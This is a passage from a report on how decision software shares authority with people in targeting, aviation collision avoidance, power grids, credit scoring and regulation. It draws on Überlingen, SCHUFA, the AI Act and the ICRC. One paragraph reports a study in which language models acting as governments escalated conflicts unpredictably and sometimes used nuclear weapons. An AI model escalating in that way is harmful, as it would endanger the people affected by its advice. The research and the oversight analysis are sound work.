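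Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, is less confident that this will happen by itself. He told O'Connor that civilian deaths often result from false assumptions that nobody challenges, and that AI that only copies existing tasks will make the same mistakes faster. He said militaries don't get features that prevent civilian harm because they rarely ask for them.

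A more accurate targeting process can still cause more harm if it is used more often. Suppose a force attacks 100 targets a day and 2% are mistakes. If new software cuts the error rate to 1% but raises the pace to 1,000 targets a day, mistakes rise from 2 a day to 10.

Whether this is an argument against the software depends on what the force would have done without it. If it would have attacked the same 1,000 sites over ten days, it would have made 20 mistakes, so the software prevents half of them. If it would have stopped after the 100 most important sites, the software adds eight mistakes. In July, the head of Central Command reportedly told Washington that the list of targets in Iran was mostly exhausted. That suggests the campaign went far beyond the most important sites, although nobody can tell from the totals which sites a slower campaign would have spared.

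Lewis thinks the biggest risk is that nobody checks the results afterwards, the last step in the table. An unnamed US official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that a school had been hit. More than 120 days later, the military had published no findings. A force that assesses its strikes slowly, or does not share the results with the people who maintain its databases and software, cannot measure the error rate that the argument depends on.

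### Tools that propose a plan

A target list doesn't specify which aircraft should attack which target, in what order, or with what support. Military staffs normally write several possible plans for this, called courses of action, and the commander chooses among them. Software that proposes courses of action produces recommendations, as GridOptions does for substations, and it likewise influences the decision by determining which options the commander sees.

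The US Air Force began testing such tools in 2025 in experiments known as DASH. Battle managers, the officers who direct aircraft during a fight, worked through simulated problems with and without software. The Air Force reported that in the second experiment the software produced recommendations in under ten seconds and generated 30 times as many options as teams of people alone. Robert Claude, a Space Force general, cautioned in September 2025 that not all of the machine's courses of action were viable.

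Later results from the series addressed that complaint. The Air Force reported that 97% of the best-performing software's solutions were viable and tactically valid. People working without it took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their solutions met the same standard.

The gap is large, but it is between the best software and people in general, and the Air Force was judging its own programme. "Viable" also means only that a plan could work, while a commander wants the best plan, or at least one whose weaknesses are known.

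A high success rate does not remove the need to check, either. If each option has a 97% chance of being valid and the errors are independent, the chance that a set of 30 contains at least one bad plan is

1 − 0.97^30 = 60%.

A battle manager who takes ten seconds to pick the most attractive of 30 software-generated plans may pick a flawed one. Reading all 30 carefully would use up much of the time the software had saved. Software that offers three well-checked plans may therefore be more useful.

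Staff can check a planning tool's output more easily than a target identification. They can test a plan in a simulator before using it, and they can find many of its possible flaws, such as an aircraft without enough fuel to return, using data that the force holds about itself. Checking a target identification can require knowing what a building is really used for, which the enemy may hide.

### Whether to use force at all

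People, not these tools, decide whether to start a war. Feldstein told O'Connor that targeting systems do not address whether more strikes lead to victory, and that leaders have confused speed and scale with success. Nine months after the first 1,000 targets, Iran was still attacking US forces in the region.

A government could also ask an AI system for advice on whether to go to war. That advice would have to predict how another government will react to something that has not happened yet, whereas a target recommendation concerns an existing object and serves aims that political leaders have already set. If a model gave an 80% chance that a bombing campaign would force a government to back down, there would not be a hundred similar campaigns against which to check the model's calibration.

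The threshold rule also requires a much higher probability here than for the power line. Suppose a model warns that a neighbouring country may attack, and the government considers attacking first. Re-routing power prevents an overload with little harm, but attacking first guarantees a war. If that war would do harm c and a surprise attack by the neighbour would do harm L, striking first does less harm on average only when the probability of the surprise attack, p, exceeds c/L. If L is a quarter larger than c, the threshold is 80%, compared with 5% for the power line. Wars are rare, and an enemy that plans one will hide the evidence, so the evidence available to a model could seldom justify so high a probability.

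Even this calculation leaves out most of what matters, including diplomacy, the lives on the other side and the chance that mobilising for war will provoke the attack it was meant to prevent. People would also disagree about c and L far more deeply than engineers disagree about the cost of an overload. In a democracy, elected leaders have the authority to settle such disagreements, not a contractor who builds a loss function into software.

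Language models may have tendencies of their own. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had models act as the governments of eight simulated countries. All five models they tested escalated conflicts in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Those models are long out of date, and their behavior in a simulation without real consequences is a poor guide to the advice they would give a real government. The experiment is still a reason to test current models before a crisis, when there is time to compare their advice across many scenarios.

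Leaders and their human advisers are not very reliable on these questions either, and a model could help by arguing against the plan they all prefer. This would require less of the model than estimating the probability of victory, because the leaders and advisers could check each objection against what they know.

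## How control rooms and cockpits divide the work

The pilots of two aircraft on a collision course have less than a minute to avoid each other, which leaves no time to weigh objections to a plan. So regulators and engineers have decided in advance most of what the software and the pilots each do. People who run power grids, railways and airspace sometimes face deadlines almost as tight, but they usually have minutes or hours, and their division of work with software is less settled.

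### Two advisories and a manoeuvre

Airliners carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which queries the transponders of nearby aircraft and estimates how soon each will be at its closest to the airliner. *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, an accident study by the US aviation regulator, the FAA, gives TCAS's warning times above 20,000 feet.

| Output | Time before closest point | What the pilots should do | Kind of output |
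|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic advisory ("traffic, traffic") | 48 seconds | Look for the other aircraft and get ready, but not manoeuvre | Prediction |
| Resolution advisory ("climb, climb") | 35 seconds | Climb or descend at once, without asking the controller | Recommendation |
| Automatic manoeuvre, on some aircraft | Straight after the resolution advisory | Watch the autopilot fly it | Decision |

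When two airliners fly straight toward each other at 450 knots each, the distance between them shrinks by one nautical mile every four seconds. At that rate, the first warning comes when they are 12 nautical miles apart and the second when they are just under nine.

In TCAS, the traffic advisory is a status display and the resolution advisory is a command display. Pilots should not manoeuvre on a traffic advisory because the display is too imprecise and the other crew might dodge in the same direction. Resolution advisories solve the second problem when both aircraft have TCAS, because their computers exchange messages so that one crew receives "climb" and the other "descend".

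Engineers wrote the rules in TCAS by hand. For its successor, ACAS X, designers assign a large penalty to a near-collision and small penalties to alerts and changes of advice. An optimisation program then works out in advance which advisory has the lowest expected penalty in each situation. The designers therefore make the value judgement in the threshold long before any pilot hears the advice. Katz (2025) lists both TCAS and ACAS X among the systems that regulators have accepted, and a European Commission (2025) rule lets larger turbine aircraft carry either the latest TCAS or ACAS Xa, a version of the new system.

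### The Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner from Moscow and a Boeing cargo aircraft were flying at 36,000 feet towards the same point near Überlingen, in southern Germany. The table follows the official German report, BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004).

| Seconds before impact | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS: "traffic, traffic" | TCAS: "traffic, traffic" |
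| 43 | The controller orders a quick descent to 35,000 feet | – |
| 36 | TCAS: "climb, climb"; the crew starts to descend | TCAS: "descend, descend"; the captain starts down two seconds later |
| 29 | The controller repeats the order | Descending |
| 22 | Descending | TCAS: "increase descent" |
| 13 | Descending | The crew reports its TCAS descent to the controller |
| 8 | TCAS: "increase climb"; the descent continues | Descending |
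| 0 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet |

All 71 people on the two aircraft died. The Tupolev's crew had noticed that the advice conflicted. A copilot with no official duties on that flight pointed out that the TCAS instruction was "climb", and the instructor in command replied, "He is guiding us down." The pilot at the controls briefly pulled back, and the descent stopped steepening. Then the controller repeated the order to descend, and the pilot pushed forward again.

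The controller did not know what TCAS had advised, and TCAS received no information about his order. He was working alone, moving between two screens ten feet apart, while maintenance had disabled his visual conflict alert and his telephone line. A controller in Karlsruhe, Germany, saw the danger and phoned him three times but could not get through. When the Boeing's crew reported that they were descending, the Zurich controller was busy with another aircraft.

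Investigators concluded that each crew had followed its own procedures. The Tupolev's manual called the controller's instructions the most important tool and TCAS an additional one, while the Boeing operator's manual put TCAS first. The manufacturer's guide described TCAS as a "backup" to air traffic control, which a reader could take to mean that the controller had priority.

The Boeing could follow TCAS and descend, or stay level as the controller expected. The Tupolev could follow TCAS and climb, or follow the controller and descend. Both descended, the only one of the four combinations that sent them in the same direction. They might have stayed apart if both crews had given priority to the same source, whether TCAS or the controller.

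A similar collision had nearly happened in January 2001, when a Japanese controller mixed up two flight numbers and told a climbing Boeing 747 to descend. Its crew obeyed him although their TCAS advised a climb, and the other aircraft also descended, as its own TCAS had advised. The 747 dived under the other aircraft at the last moment, seriously injuring nine people on board. Japan's recommendation that pilots should always comply with TCAS reached ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, a few weeks after Überlingen.

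### Which instruction comes first

Since November 2003, ICAO has required pilots to follow a resolution advisory even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, and has forbidden them to manoeuvre in the opposite direction. The UK CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)* sets out the same rule, which is binding in British law. (ACAS is the general name for systems such as TCAS.) Pilots may depart from the advisory only if following it would endanger the aircraft. ICAO ranks warnings of a stall, windshear or nearby ground above the advisory.

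During a TCAS resolution advisory, controllers must not try to alter the aircraft's path until the pilot reports "clear of conflict", according to *ACAS*, a guide for controllers. They are not responsible for separating that aircraft while it follows the advisory. The guide also gives technical reasons to prefer TCAS at that point: its altitude data are more accurate than radar, and it reassesses its advice every second. A resolution advisory also means that the normal methods of separation have probably already failed.

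The pilot still has the authority to refuse a resolution advisory, but the rule leaves little to decide, so this formal recommendation is close to a decision in practice. Regulators intended this, whereas the police and employers described earlier may have come to treat recommendations this way out of habit.

### What pilots do with the advice

Pilots do not always comply with resolution advisories. In *What's Going On Up There?* (2020), Drozdowski and Michalski of EUROCONTROL, Europe's air traffic organisation, examined a year of radar data covering more than nine million flight hours and 1,373 advisories. They classified the pilots' first response in each case that lasted long enough.

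| Response | After 8 seconds | After 12 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Followed | 38% | 55% |
| Too weak | 24% | 16% |
| Opposite direction | 34% | 18% |
| Excessive | 4% | 11% |

Unlike the first column, the second leaves out advisories that ended within 12 seconds. Radar lags behind the aircraft by up to three seconds, and the software that smooths its tracks can give the wrong climb rate. Some of the "opposite" responses may therefore be late ones. The study could not determine whether poor compliance had made flying less safe.

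Pilots give a much lower figure for non-compliance. The *TCAS RA Survey* estimated that they do not follow about 11% of advisories, though they probably did not count slow or weak responses as failures to follow. Their most common reason for not following one, in 45% of cases, was that they had seen the other aircraft or were already avoiding it. ICAO warns that the aircraft a pilot sees may not be the one that caused the advisory, especially at night.

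False alarms may also contribute. Two-thirds of the advisories in the radar study were instructions to level off. TCAS often issues these when an aircraft climbs or descends quickly towards its assigned altitude, even though the controller has separated the traffic correctly. A pilot who already intends to level off may see little need to respond quickly.

*TCAS Needs Your Help!*, by the pilots' and controllers' federations IFALPA and IFATCA, responded to the radar study by calling for regular training. Airbus' *Safe Handling of TCAS Alerts* promotes two technical remedies, one that reduces needless alerts and one that links TCAS to the autopilot, which can fly the manoeuvre itself. Airbus sells both functions, but its case for the autopilot applies even to careful pilots. The BFU found that the Boeing's captain, who responded correctly and almost at once, still took about 12 seconds to reach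 the required rate of descent.

### Contingency analysis on the grid

Grid operators rarely have to respond in 35 seconds, because they look for possible failures before they happen. In contingency analysis, software simulates the loss of each line, transformer or generator in turn and calculates whether the rest of the grid could keep working. The usual standard, known as N−1, is that losing any one element should not overload another.

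Suppose three identical power lines run side by side, each with a limit of 100 megawatts, and together carry 210. Each carries 70, so no meter shows a problem. If one fails, the other two must carry 105 each, which is over their limit. If one of those then disconnects, the last line must carry all 210 and will fail too. The software flags this danger before any line fails.

A grid with 1,000 elements requires 1,000 such simulations. Checking every pair of failures would take 499,500 (1,000 × 999 / 2), which is one reason operators normally plan for single failures. The output is a conditional prediction of what would happen if a line failed. It doesn't include the probability of that failure, which comes from past failures or a separate model.

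The operator can act before anything fails, for example by reducing the flow to 200 megawatts. Or the operator can wait and reduce it only if a line fails, provided the remaining lines can tolerate 105% for a while. Mussi, Metelli and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures*, call the latest moment at which this is possible the "last time to decide":

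last time to decide = deadline − time the action takes.

If the lines will disconnect 20 minutes after the failure and a generator needs 15 minutes to change its output, the operator has five minutes to choose. Splitting a busbar might take two minutes, which would leave 18.

Waiting is often cheaper. Suppose that acting in advance costs 1, the chance of a failure is 2%, and the emergency remedy costs 3. The remedy fails 1% of the time, which causes a blackout costing 1,000. The expected cost of waiting is

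0.02 × (3 + 0.01 × 1,000) = 0.26.

If the remedy fails 10% of the time instead, perhaps because the operator is handling too many other problems, the expected cost rises to 2.06. The case for acting early therefore depends partly on how well people would perform in a later emergency.

### Assistants for power, rail and air traffic

Mussi and colleagues write for AI4REALNET, a European research project that includes grid, rail and air traffic organisations. They report that grid engineers mostly search for remedies by hand, test them in a simulator, and have little access to automated assistants. One exception is TenneT's GridOptions, which prepares plans the evening before.

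The proposed assistant would work in real time. It would take in measurements, switch positions, forecasts of supply and demand, maintenance schedules, market signals, and information about risks such as storms or large public events. It would also need data on which actions are available, since some switches need time to cool down before they can operate again. It would then recommend an action or strategy and learn from the operator's response.

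For railways and airspace, the project describes several ways to divide the authority.

| | The task | With more human authority | With more machine authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rail | Change trains' speeds, routes or platforms after a disruption | Operators and AI propose and check each other's plans | AI detects problems and changes the schedule; supervisors review its performance and adjust its settings |
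| Air traffic | Split or merge the regions of airspace that controllers manage | Supervisors evaluate recommendations, ask for explanations and adjust the plan | AI acts with approval or, at the highest level, acts first and lets people revise the result |

In the highly automated version of the railway, supervisors set rules for the software instead of choosing between two late trains. They decide what length of delay triggers a change and which kinds of train have priority, and the software applies those settings all day. Supervisors still exercise judgement, but a badly chosen setting affects hundreds of trains before anyone notices a pattern.

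There is much less evidence on how control-room staff use such assistants than on how pilots respond to TCAS. Mussi and colleagues set out use cases and research needs, and say that real examples of systems in which people and AI learn from each other remain limited. They also say it is an open question how far human oversight is feasible. GridOptions' developers showed that its plans were good, but not whether an operator would notice a bad one. Researchers could test that by giving experienced operators an assistant that is occasionally wrong, running a simulated shift with and without it, and counting the overloads.

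### Regulators' levels of authority

Regulators have their own scales for how much authority AI has. The table compares the scale in the EU aviation safety agency's 2024 guidance with the one in the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's AI plan for 2023 to 2027, though the rows match only roughly.

| Division of work | EU aviation agency | US nuclear regulator |
|---|---|---|
| AI informs or advises; a person decides | Level 1 | Level 1 ("insight") or 2 ("collaboration") |
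| AI acts under a person's direction, or shares decisions with that person | Level 2 | Level 3 ("operation"), if AI decides under supervision |
| AI acts largely by itself, but a person can step in | Level 3A | Level 3 |
| AI acts without human oversight | Level 3B | Level 4 ("fully autonomous") |

The aviation agency divides level 1 into support for gathering and analysing information (1A) and support for choosing an action (1B), much as the four-stage model does. The nuclear regulator puts a recommendation in level 1 if it could not affect a plant's safety or control, and in level 2 if it could and a person checks it and carries it out. Scheduling software might therefore change level if a plant began using it for safety equipment.

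Neither scale accounts for a duty to follow the system's advice. TCAS is not an AI system in the sense used in these documents, but if it were, a resolution advisory would count as advice to a pilot with full authority, even though the law requires the pilot to follow it in almost every case.

The FAA's 2003 design standard, which lists the ten levels of automation described earlier, shows the same tension. It recommends that automation go no further than suggesting an action when uncertainty and risk are high, and that decision aids supply data for a judgement instead of commands. TCAS, by contrast, issues commands in one of the riskiest situations in aviation. The standard does make an exception for cases where the user has too little time to decide, in which it allows automation that the user cannot override.

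### Four modes of oversight

*Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) links the choice of authority mode to the task and adds a fourth mode, human in command, to the usual three.

| Mode | The person's role | Where they would use it |
|---|---|---|
| Human out of the loop | None in routine operation | Balancing electrical load within milliseconds; stopping a cascade |
| Human on the loop | Supervises and can interrupt | Predictive maintenance; steady operation |
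| Human in the loop | Must approve each action | Restoring service; reconfiguring a network |
| Human in command | Sets goals, limits and rules for escalation | Large failures, cyberattacks and disaster recovery |

They then apply the modes to robots and drones in different sectors. For machines that inspect power lines and pipelines, they recommend a human on or in the loop, with a human in command during a large outage. In hospitals, they make human approval the default. In space, where signals arrive late and nobody can reach the machine, they accept full automation for routine work but leave the mission's aims to people.

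Sharma and Pursiainen argue for these recommendations but do not test them. Their criteria can also conflict, as in a cascading power failure, where the high stakes favour human approval but the short deadlines favour automation. They assign stopping the cascade to the fully automatic mode and managing the wider crisis to human command. This makes sense if people set the limits beforehand and the machine applies them when there is no time for human approval.

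A single control room would therefore use several modes at once, from relays that act alone to managers who decide which customers must keep their supply in an emergency.

### Cascades, alarms and rare events

A radiologist can finish one scan before starting the next, but a power grid keeps running while its operators decide what to do. Each action changes the situation for the next one, and doing nothing also has consequences. If an operator rejects the first step of a five-step switching plan, the other four may no longer be safe. A test that scores each recommendation separately will miss this problem.

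Errors can also spread beyond the grid. Sharma and Pursiainen point out that failures often spread through electricity and communications to other sectors. They argue that AI handles variation well when it has seen it in its data, but handles surprises poorly. A cascade is likely to be such a surprise because it puts the grid in a state that rarely appears in the records.

One fault can set off hundreds of alarms, because it triggers one at every instrument it affects. In the last 11 minutes before an explosion at an oil refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, in 1994, the operators received 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds. Each alarm may have been accurate, but nobody could read them all. Sharma and Pursiainen recommend software that groups the alarms and shows the probable cause first. Such software also determines which alarms the operator does not see, so it could hide an alarm that contradicts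 a wrong diagnosis.

Missing alarms can be just as dangerous. Before the 2003 blackout in the north-eastern United States and Canada, the alarm software at an Ohio power company stopped working. The operators did not realise this and took the lack of alarms to mean that the grid was healthy. They had done the job for years, but still made an error of omission like those in the laboratory.

Serious events are also too rare to learn from directly. In the EUROCONTROL data, a resolution advisory occurred once every 6,567 flight hours. A pilot flying 851 hours a year, as the Boeing's captain at Überlingen had in the previous year, would receive one about every eight years. Simulators can give pilots and grid operators the missing practice, but only for failures that somebody has thought of. The FAA's standard requires that people remain able to run a system by hand if the automation fails, which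 also guards against the loss of skill discussed earlier.

### Where a machine should act first

Human approval helps when a person blocks a wrong action and does harm when the person delays or misses a right one. Suppose the machine's proposed action is right with probability r. The person carries out a share a of the right actions in time and blocks a share b of the wrong ones. If a wrong action does k times as much harm as failing to take a right one, automatic action is safer when

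r × (1 − a) > k × (1 − r) × b.

Suppose a machine is right 99% of the time and a person blocks every wrong action. If the person carries out only 55% of the right actions in time, as in the radar study at 12 seconds, automatic action is safer unless a wrong manoeuvre is more than about 45 times as harmful as a missing one. If the person carries out 95%, the threshold drops to about five times. The 55% figure is pessimistic, because a late or weak manoeuvre may still prevent a collision. With an hour to decide, a person might carry out every right action, and the only drawback of requiring approval would then be the extra effort.

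Collision avoidance suits automatic action because the deadline is short, the goal is clear, and a mistaken climb of a few hundred feet is usually harmless. Automatic action also suits protective relays, since a person could not disconnect a faulty line quickly enough to prevent damage. But a relay protects its own line regardless of where the power will go next. In 2003, relays disconnected lines that were overloaded but undamaged, which helped the blackout spread.

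That blackout left about 50 million people without power. Its final cascade took around seven minutes, far too little time for operators in different companies to agree on a plan. But the cascade began about an hour after the first major line was lost. During that hour, operators with working alarms could have cut off some customers in Ohio to save the rest of the grid.

Automatic systems can also cut off customers within seconds when the grid's frequency falls too low. Engineers and public officials have to choose in advance which districts lose power first and which hospitals stay connected. They can take months over that choice and consult the people it affects, which neither an operator nor an automatic system can do during a cascading failure.

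## Where the law separates advice from decisions

Officials who choose in advance which districts lose power have made a decision, even if an automatic system carries it out months later. When software advises a bank or an army, it can be harder to say who decided and when. A company whose software only gives advice may owe nothing to the person affected, but if the law treats the same output as a decision, the company may have to explain it, let the person contest it, or stop producing it.

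### A credit score that counted as a decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract with that person, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on the contract or consent exception must at least let the person ask for human intervention, state their view and contest the decision.

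SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates the probability that a person will repay a loan and supplies it to lenders. After a lender refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but said the weight of each factor was a trade secret. It also said that lenders made the actual decisions.

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) examined whether the score met the three conditions in Article 22.

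| Condition | The Court's answer |
|---|---|
| There is a decision | The term is broad enough to include a calculated score |
| It is based solely on automated processing | Software produced the score by evaluating personal data |
| It has legal or similarly significant effects | Banks refused a loan in almost all cases where the score was too low |

The Court asked whether software alone had produced the score, not the loan refusal, so a bank employee who read the score and signed the refusal would not change the answer. The employee could make a difference only by relying less on the score.

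Under the definitions used so far, the score is a prediction, because it estimates how likely someone is to repay and doesn't specify an action. The Court treated it as a decision because it played "a determining role" in whether credit was granted. SCHUFA may therefore produce such scores only if one of the exceptions applies, and people are protected even if they haven't objected.

The Court also wanted to prevent applicants from being left without an explanation of their score. If only the bank's refusal were a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score. The bank would have to, but it generally could not, because it does not know how SCHUFA calculates scores.

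The weakest part of the reasoning is the evidence that scores influenced the banks' decisions. The CJEU took the "almost all cases" finding from the German court that referred the dispute. People with low scores may also have low incomes, so banks might have refused some of them anyway. The Durham police's risk tool raised the same problem.

### Proving that a score was decisive

PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions* describes a later split among German courts over how an applicant could prove that a score had been decisive. In 2025, the regional court in Bayreuth presumed that the score was decisive unless SCHUFA could show otherwise. It reasoned that in highly automated mass lending, a bad score almost always leads to a refusal. Higher courts in Nuremberg and Munich required specific proof in each case, partly because lenders also have to consider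 income and assets.

In January 2026, the higher regional court in Bamberg went further, holding that creating or transmitting a score is not enough to trigger Article 22 (OLG Bamberg, *Keine Ansprüche gegen Auskunftei aufgrund der automatischen Erstellung eines Score-Werts*, 2026). The article applies only if the automated decision takes legal effect directly, without a third party exercising its own responsibility in between. This is hard to reconcile with the CJEU's ruling, which treated SCHUFA's scoring as a decision even though a bank stood between SCHUFA and the applicant.

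Germany's Federal Court of Justice set out a compromise on 21 October 2026, as Nicolas (2026) reports in *SCHUFA-Urteil*. SCHUFA must explain how it calculated a score only if the score was decisive for something with significant consequences, such as a refused contract. The court presumes that a score was decisive if SCHUFA sent it to a company that soon afterwards made an adverse decision.

Suppose a lender obtains scores for 1,000 applicants and promptly refuses 200 of them. If 120 would have failed on income alone, the score determined the outcome in only 80 cases, but the presumption initially covers all 200. The presumption therefore overstates SCHUFA's influence, but it is still a sensible starting point because the lender, unlike the applicant, has records that could show why it refused someone.

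The court sent the four cases back to the lower court in Dresden, which must also decide how much SCHUFA has to disclose if the claimants prove their right to an explanation. Hesse (2026) notes in *SCHUFA vor Gericht* that SCHUFA need not provide anything more for now. But the information it gave the claimants in 2023 would not be enough.

An earlier CJEU judgment, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), gives some guidance on what an explanation should contain. The company must explain in understandable terms how it used the person's data to reach the result, so handing over a complex formula is not enough. It may be able to do this by showing how different data would have changed the result, for example by telling an applicant that one fewer unpaid bill would have raised the score above the lender's cutoff.

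Austria's Supreme Administrative Court also requires an actual decision. Its June 2026 judgment (Verwaltungsgerichtshof, 2026) concerned a man whose credit score a mail-order company had looked up in 2019. The company could automatically refuse to let customers pay by invoice or in instalments, but the lower court had not established whether it had made any such decision about him. The higher court held that the company's possible use of the score was not enough.

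In *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* (2026), Hubrig objects that people can now examine a scoring system only after it has harmed them. The rulings follow from the CJEU's test, since a score that no lender has used has not determined anything. But they make it harder to find a mistake in the weighting before applying for a home loan. A new German provision, which took effect on 20 November 2026, is meant to give scoring its own legal basis under Article 22, so later disputes may concern the provision's conditions more than whether a score is a decision.

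### When a person signs the decision

If the bank's own software calculates the score and an employee approves each refusal, the bank might argue that the software only advises. The legal commentary *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)* says that "mere recommendations" do not count as decisions. After the SCHUFA ruling, the bank can safely rely on this only when the recommendation does not largely determine the outcome.

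Courts and regulators have also looked at what the employee does. European data protection authorities' 2018 guidelines require meaningful involvement by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. In 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered the cases of drivers whom Uber had removed from its platform after its software flagged possible fraud. Uber said employees had reviewed the cases, but the court found no proof that their role had been much more than symbolic. In Britain, a 2025 act now explicitly treats a decision as solely automated if no human is meaningfully involved.

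A signature alone therefore does not turn a decision into advice. It is less clear how much checking would be enough, because a bank employee could spend ten minutes on each file and still follow the score every time.

### Influence and oversight in the EU's AI Act

The GDPR applies only to personal data, so it has little bearing on an operator's decision to split a busbar. The EU's AI Act covers some of the software used to run power grids, including software that only gives advice.

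The Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists many of these, including credit scoring and AI used as a safety component in running road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. A safety component is one that performs a safety function or whose failure could endanger people or property. Software that warns of overloads would probably qualify, but software that only looks for cheaper ways to meet demand might not. Safety systems in aircraft and trains come mainly under separate laws.

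Article 6(3) exempts systems on the list that pose no significant risk, including because they do not materially influence the outcome of decisions. A system may qualify if it does one of four things:

- performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting incoming documents;
- improves the result of work that a person has already finished;
- detects departures from earlier decision patterns, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
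- performs a preparatory task for an assessment.

A tool that puts maintenance reports in a standard format could qualify for the exemption. If regulators considered GridOptions a safety component, it would have difficulty qualifying because it determines which switching plans the operator sees. The exemption is of little use to developers of decision-support tools, since customers buy these tools to influence decisions.

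In SCHUFA's case, the CJEU rejected the argument that a score only prepares for someone else's decision. The Act's exemption for preparatory tasks looks similar, but credit agencies can't use it, because a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk. For listed systems that don't profile people, providers first assess for themselves whether the exemption applies and must document their assessment, so a provider could describe an influential tool as preparatory until a regulator checked.

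Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to interpret the output, ignore or reverse it, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware that they may rely too much on the output (automation bias), particularly when a system provides information or recommendations for human decisions.

Article 14 describes automation bias accurately, but making operators aware of it is a weak remedy. In Skitka's experiment, training people about automation bias did not reduce errors of omission, in which they miss problems that the software fails to flag. An organisation could satisfy a narrow reading of Article 14 by putting a warning on the screen, and its operators could still make these errors. Regulators could ask for better evidence, because the article also requires more broadly that oversight be effective.

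The Act is more specific about systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. In general, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Unlike in the tie-breaker arrangement, both people already know whom the system has identified, so the same suggestion could mislead them both.

The Act also gives people affected by many high-risk systems a right to an explanation of the system's role in a decision about them. Unlike Article 22, this right applies even when a human genuinely made the decision, but it does not cover critical infrastructure. A household that loses power because an operator followed a system's recommendation could not use this right to demand an explanation.

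Most of these duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them for the systems in Annex III from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as machinery and medical devices, they start on 2 August 2028. Until the duties apply, a grid company can design its procedures around Article 14, but nobody can enforce the article against it.

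The Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. This exclusion depends on how a system is used, so an image-recognition model that an army uses to find vehicles is excluded, but the same model could be covered if a police force used it. Military targeting software can therefore influence a decision more than a credit score does, yet the Act places no duties on the people who make or use it.

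### Medical software that a clinician can review

Whether US law treats medical software as a medical device depends partly on whether a clinician can check its advice. Under a 2016 statute, some software that supports clinicians' decisions is not a medical device, so its makers do not need approval or clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). To qualify, the software must give the clinician enough information to review the basis of its recommendations independently, so that the clinician does not have to rely primarily on them.

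The exemption does not cover software that analyses medical images or signals, however clearly it explains its results. Systems that mark polyps during a colonoscopy or score mammograms are therefore devices, even though a doctor makes the diagnosis. The FDA also considers how much time the clinician has, because someone who must act immediately on a warning that a patient is about to deteriorate cannot properly review even a full explanation.

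In its 2022 guidance, the FDA expected exempt software to offer a range of options and treated a single specific recommendation as a sign that the software directed care. The agency relaxed this in revised guidance in January 2026, and now does not intend to enforce the device rules against software that gives one recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate, if the software meets the other conditions.

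This change shifts the test from how many options the software gives to whether the clinician can check them, which seems reasonable. The sepsis experiment found no significant difference between giving one recommendation and giving two or three options to consider. But somebody still has to judge that only one option is appropriate. If the developer makes that judgment when designing the software, the clinician may never learn which alternatives the software left out.

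### People who plan or decide upon an attack

The law of armed conflict places duties on planners as well as on the commander who gives the final order. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, applies to "those who plan or decide upon an attack". They must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, choose means and methods that minimise civilian harm, and refrain from an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Anyone carrying out an attack must cancel or suspend it if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian.

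Staff officers who nominate a target therefore have these duties even if they call their work advice, and a commander still has them after receiving a recommendation. The United States, Israel and Iran have not ratified the treaty, but the main duties to take precautions also exist in customary law, which binds states without a treaty.

*Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), applies these duties to decision-support systems. The ICRC accepts that commanders may use software, and notes that it could help them take account of more information. But the ICRC maintains that humans must make the legal judgements, such as whether expected civilian harm is excessive, and that they remain responsible for them. Relying solely on one system's output to judge whether a target is lawful would probably not be enough.

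The ICRC is also concerned about software that merges several steps into one output. It gives the example of a system that is 85% confident that a vehicle is an enemy tank posing a threat, and recommends striking it with long-range artillery. An officer who approves this single recommendation accepts an identification, a threat assessment and a choice of weapon. Different people might once have questioned each of these. The ICRC wants users to be able to check the output against another source and to have enough time to think about it.

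How much the duty requires depends on what is feasible. When the United Kingdom ratified the treaty in 1998, it defined "feasible" as what is practically possible in the circumstances at the time, including military considerations. A commander who has three minutes before a missile launcher disappears can do less than one who has three days. Software could therefore make the duty more demanding. If it can compare a target record with a recent satellite image in seconds, an armed force will find it harder to argue that the comparison was not feasible.

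A force may also be partly responsible for its own time pressure, as when staff have weeks to prepare a list but try to approve a thousand targets in a day. A court or investigator would then have reason to ask whether a slower schedule was feasible, as well as whether the officer used the available seconds well.

### Weapon systems and the software before them

The January 2023 version of US Defense Department Directive 3000.09 requires weapon designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It classes weapons with a human in the loop as semi-autonomous and those with a human on or out of the loop as autonomous. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding, a review that semi-autonomous weapons do not need.

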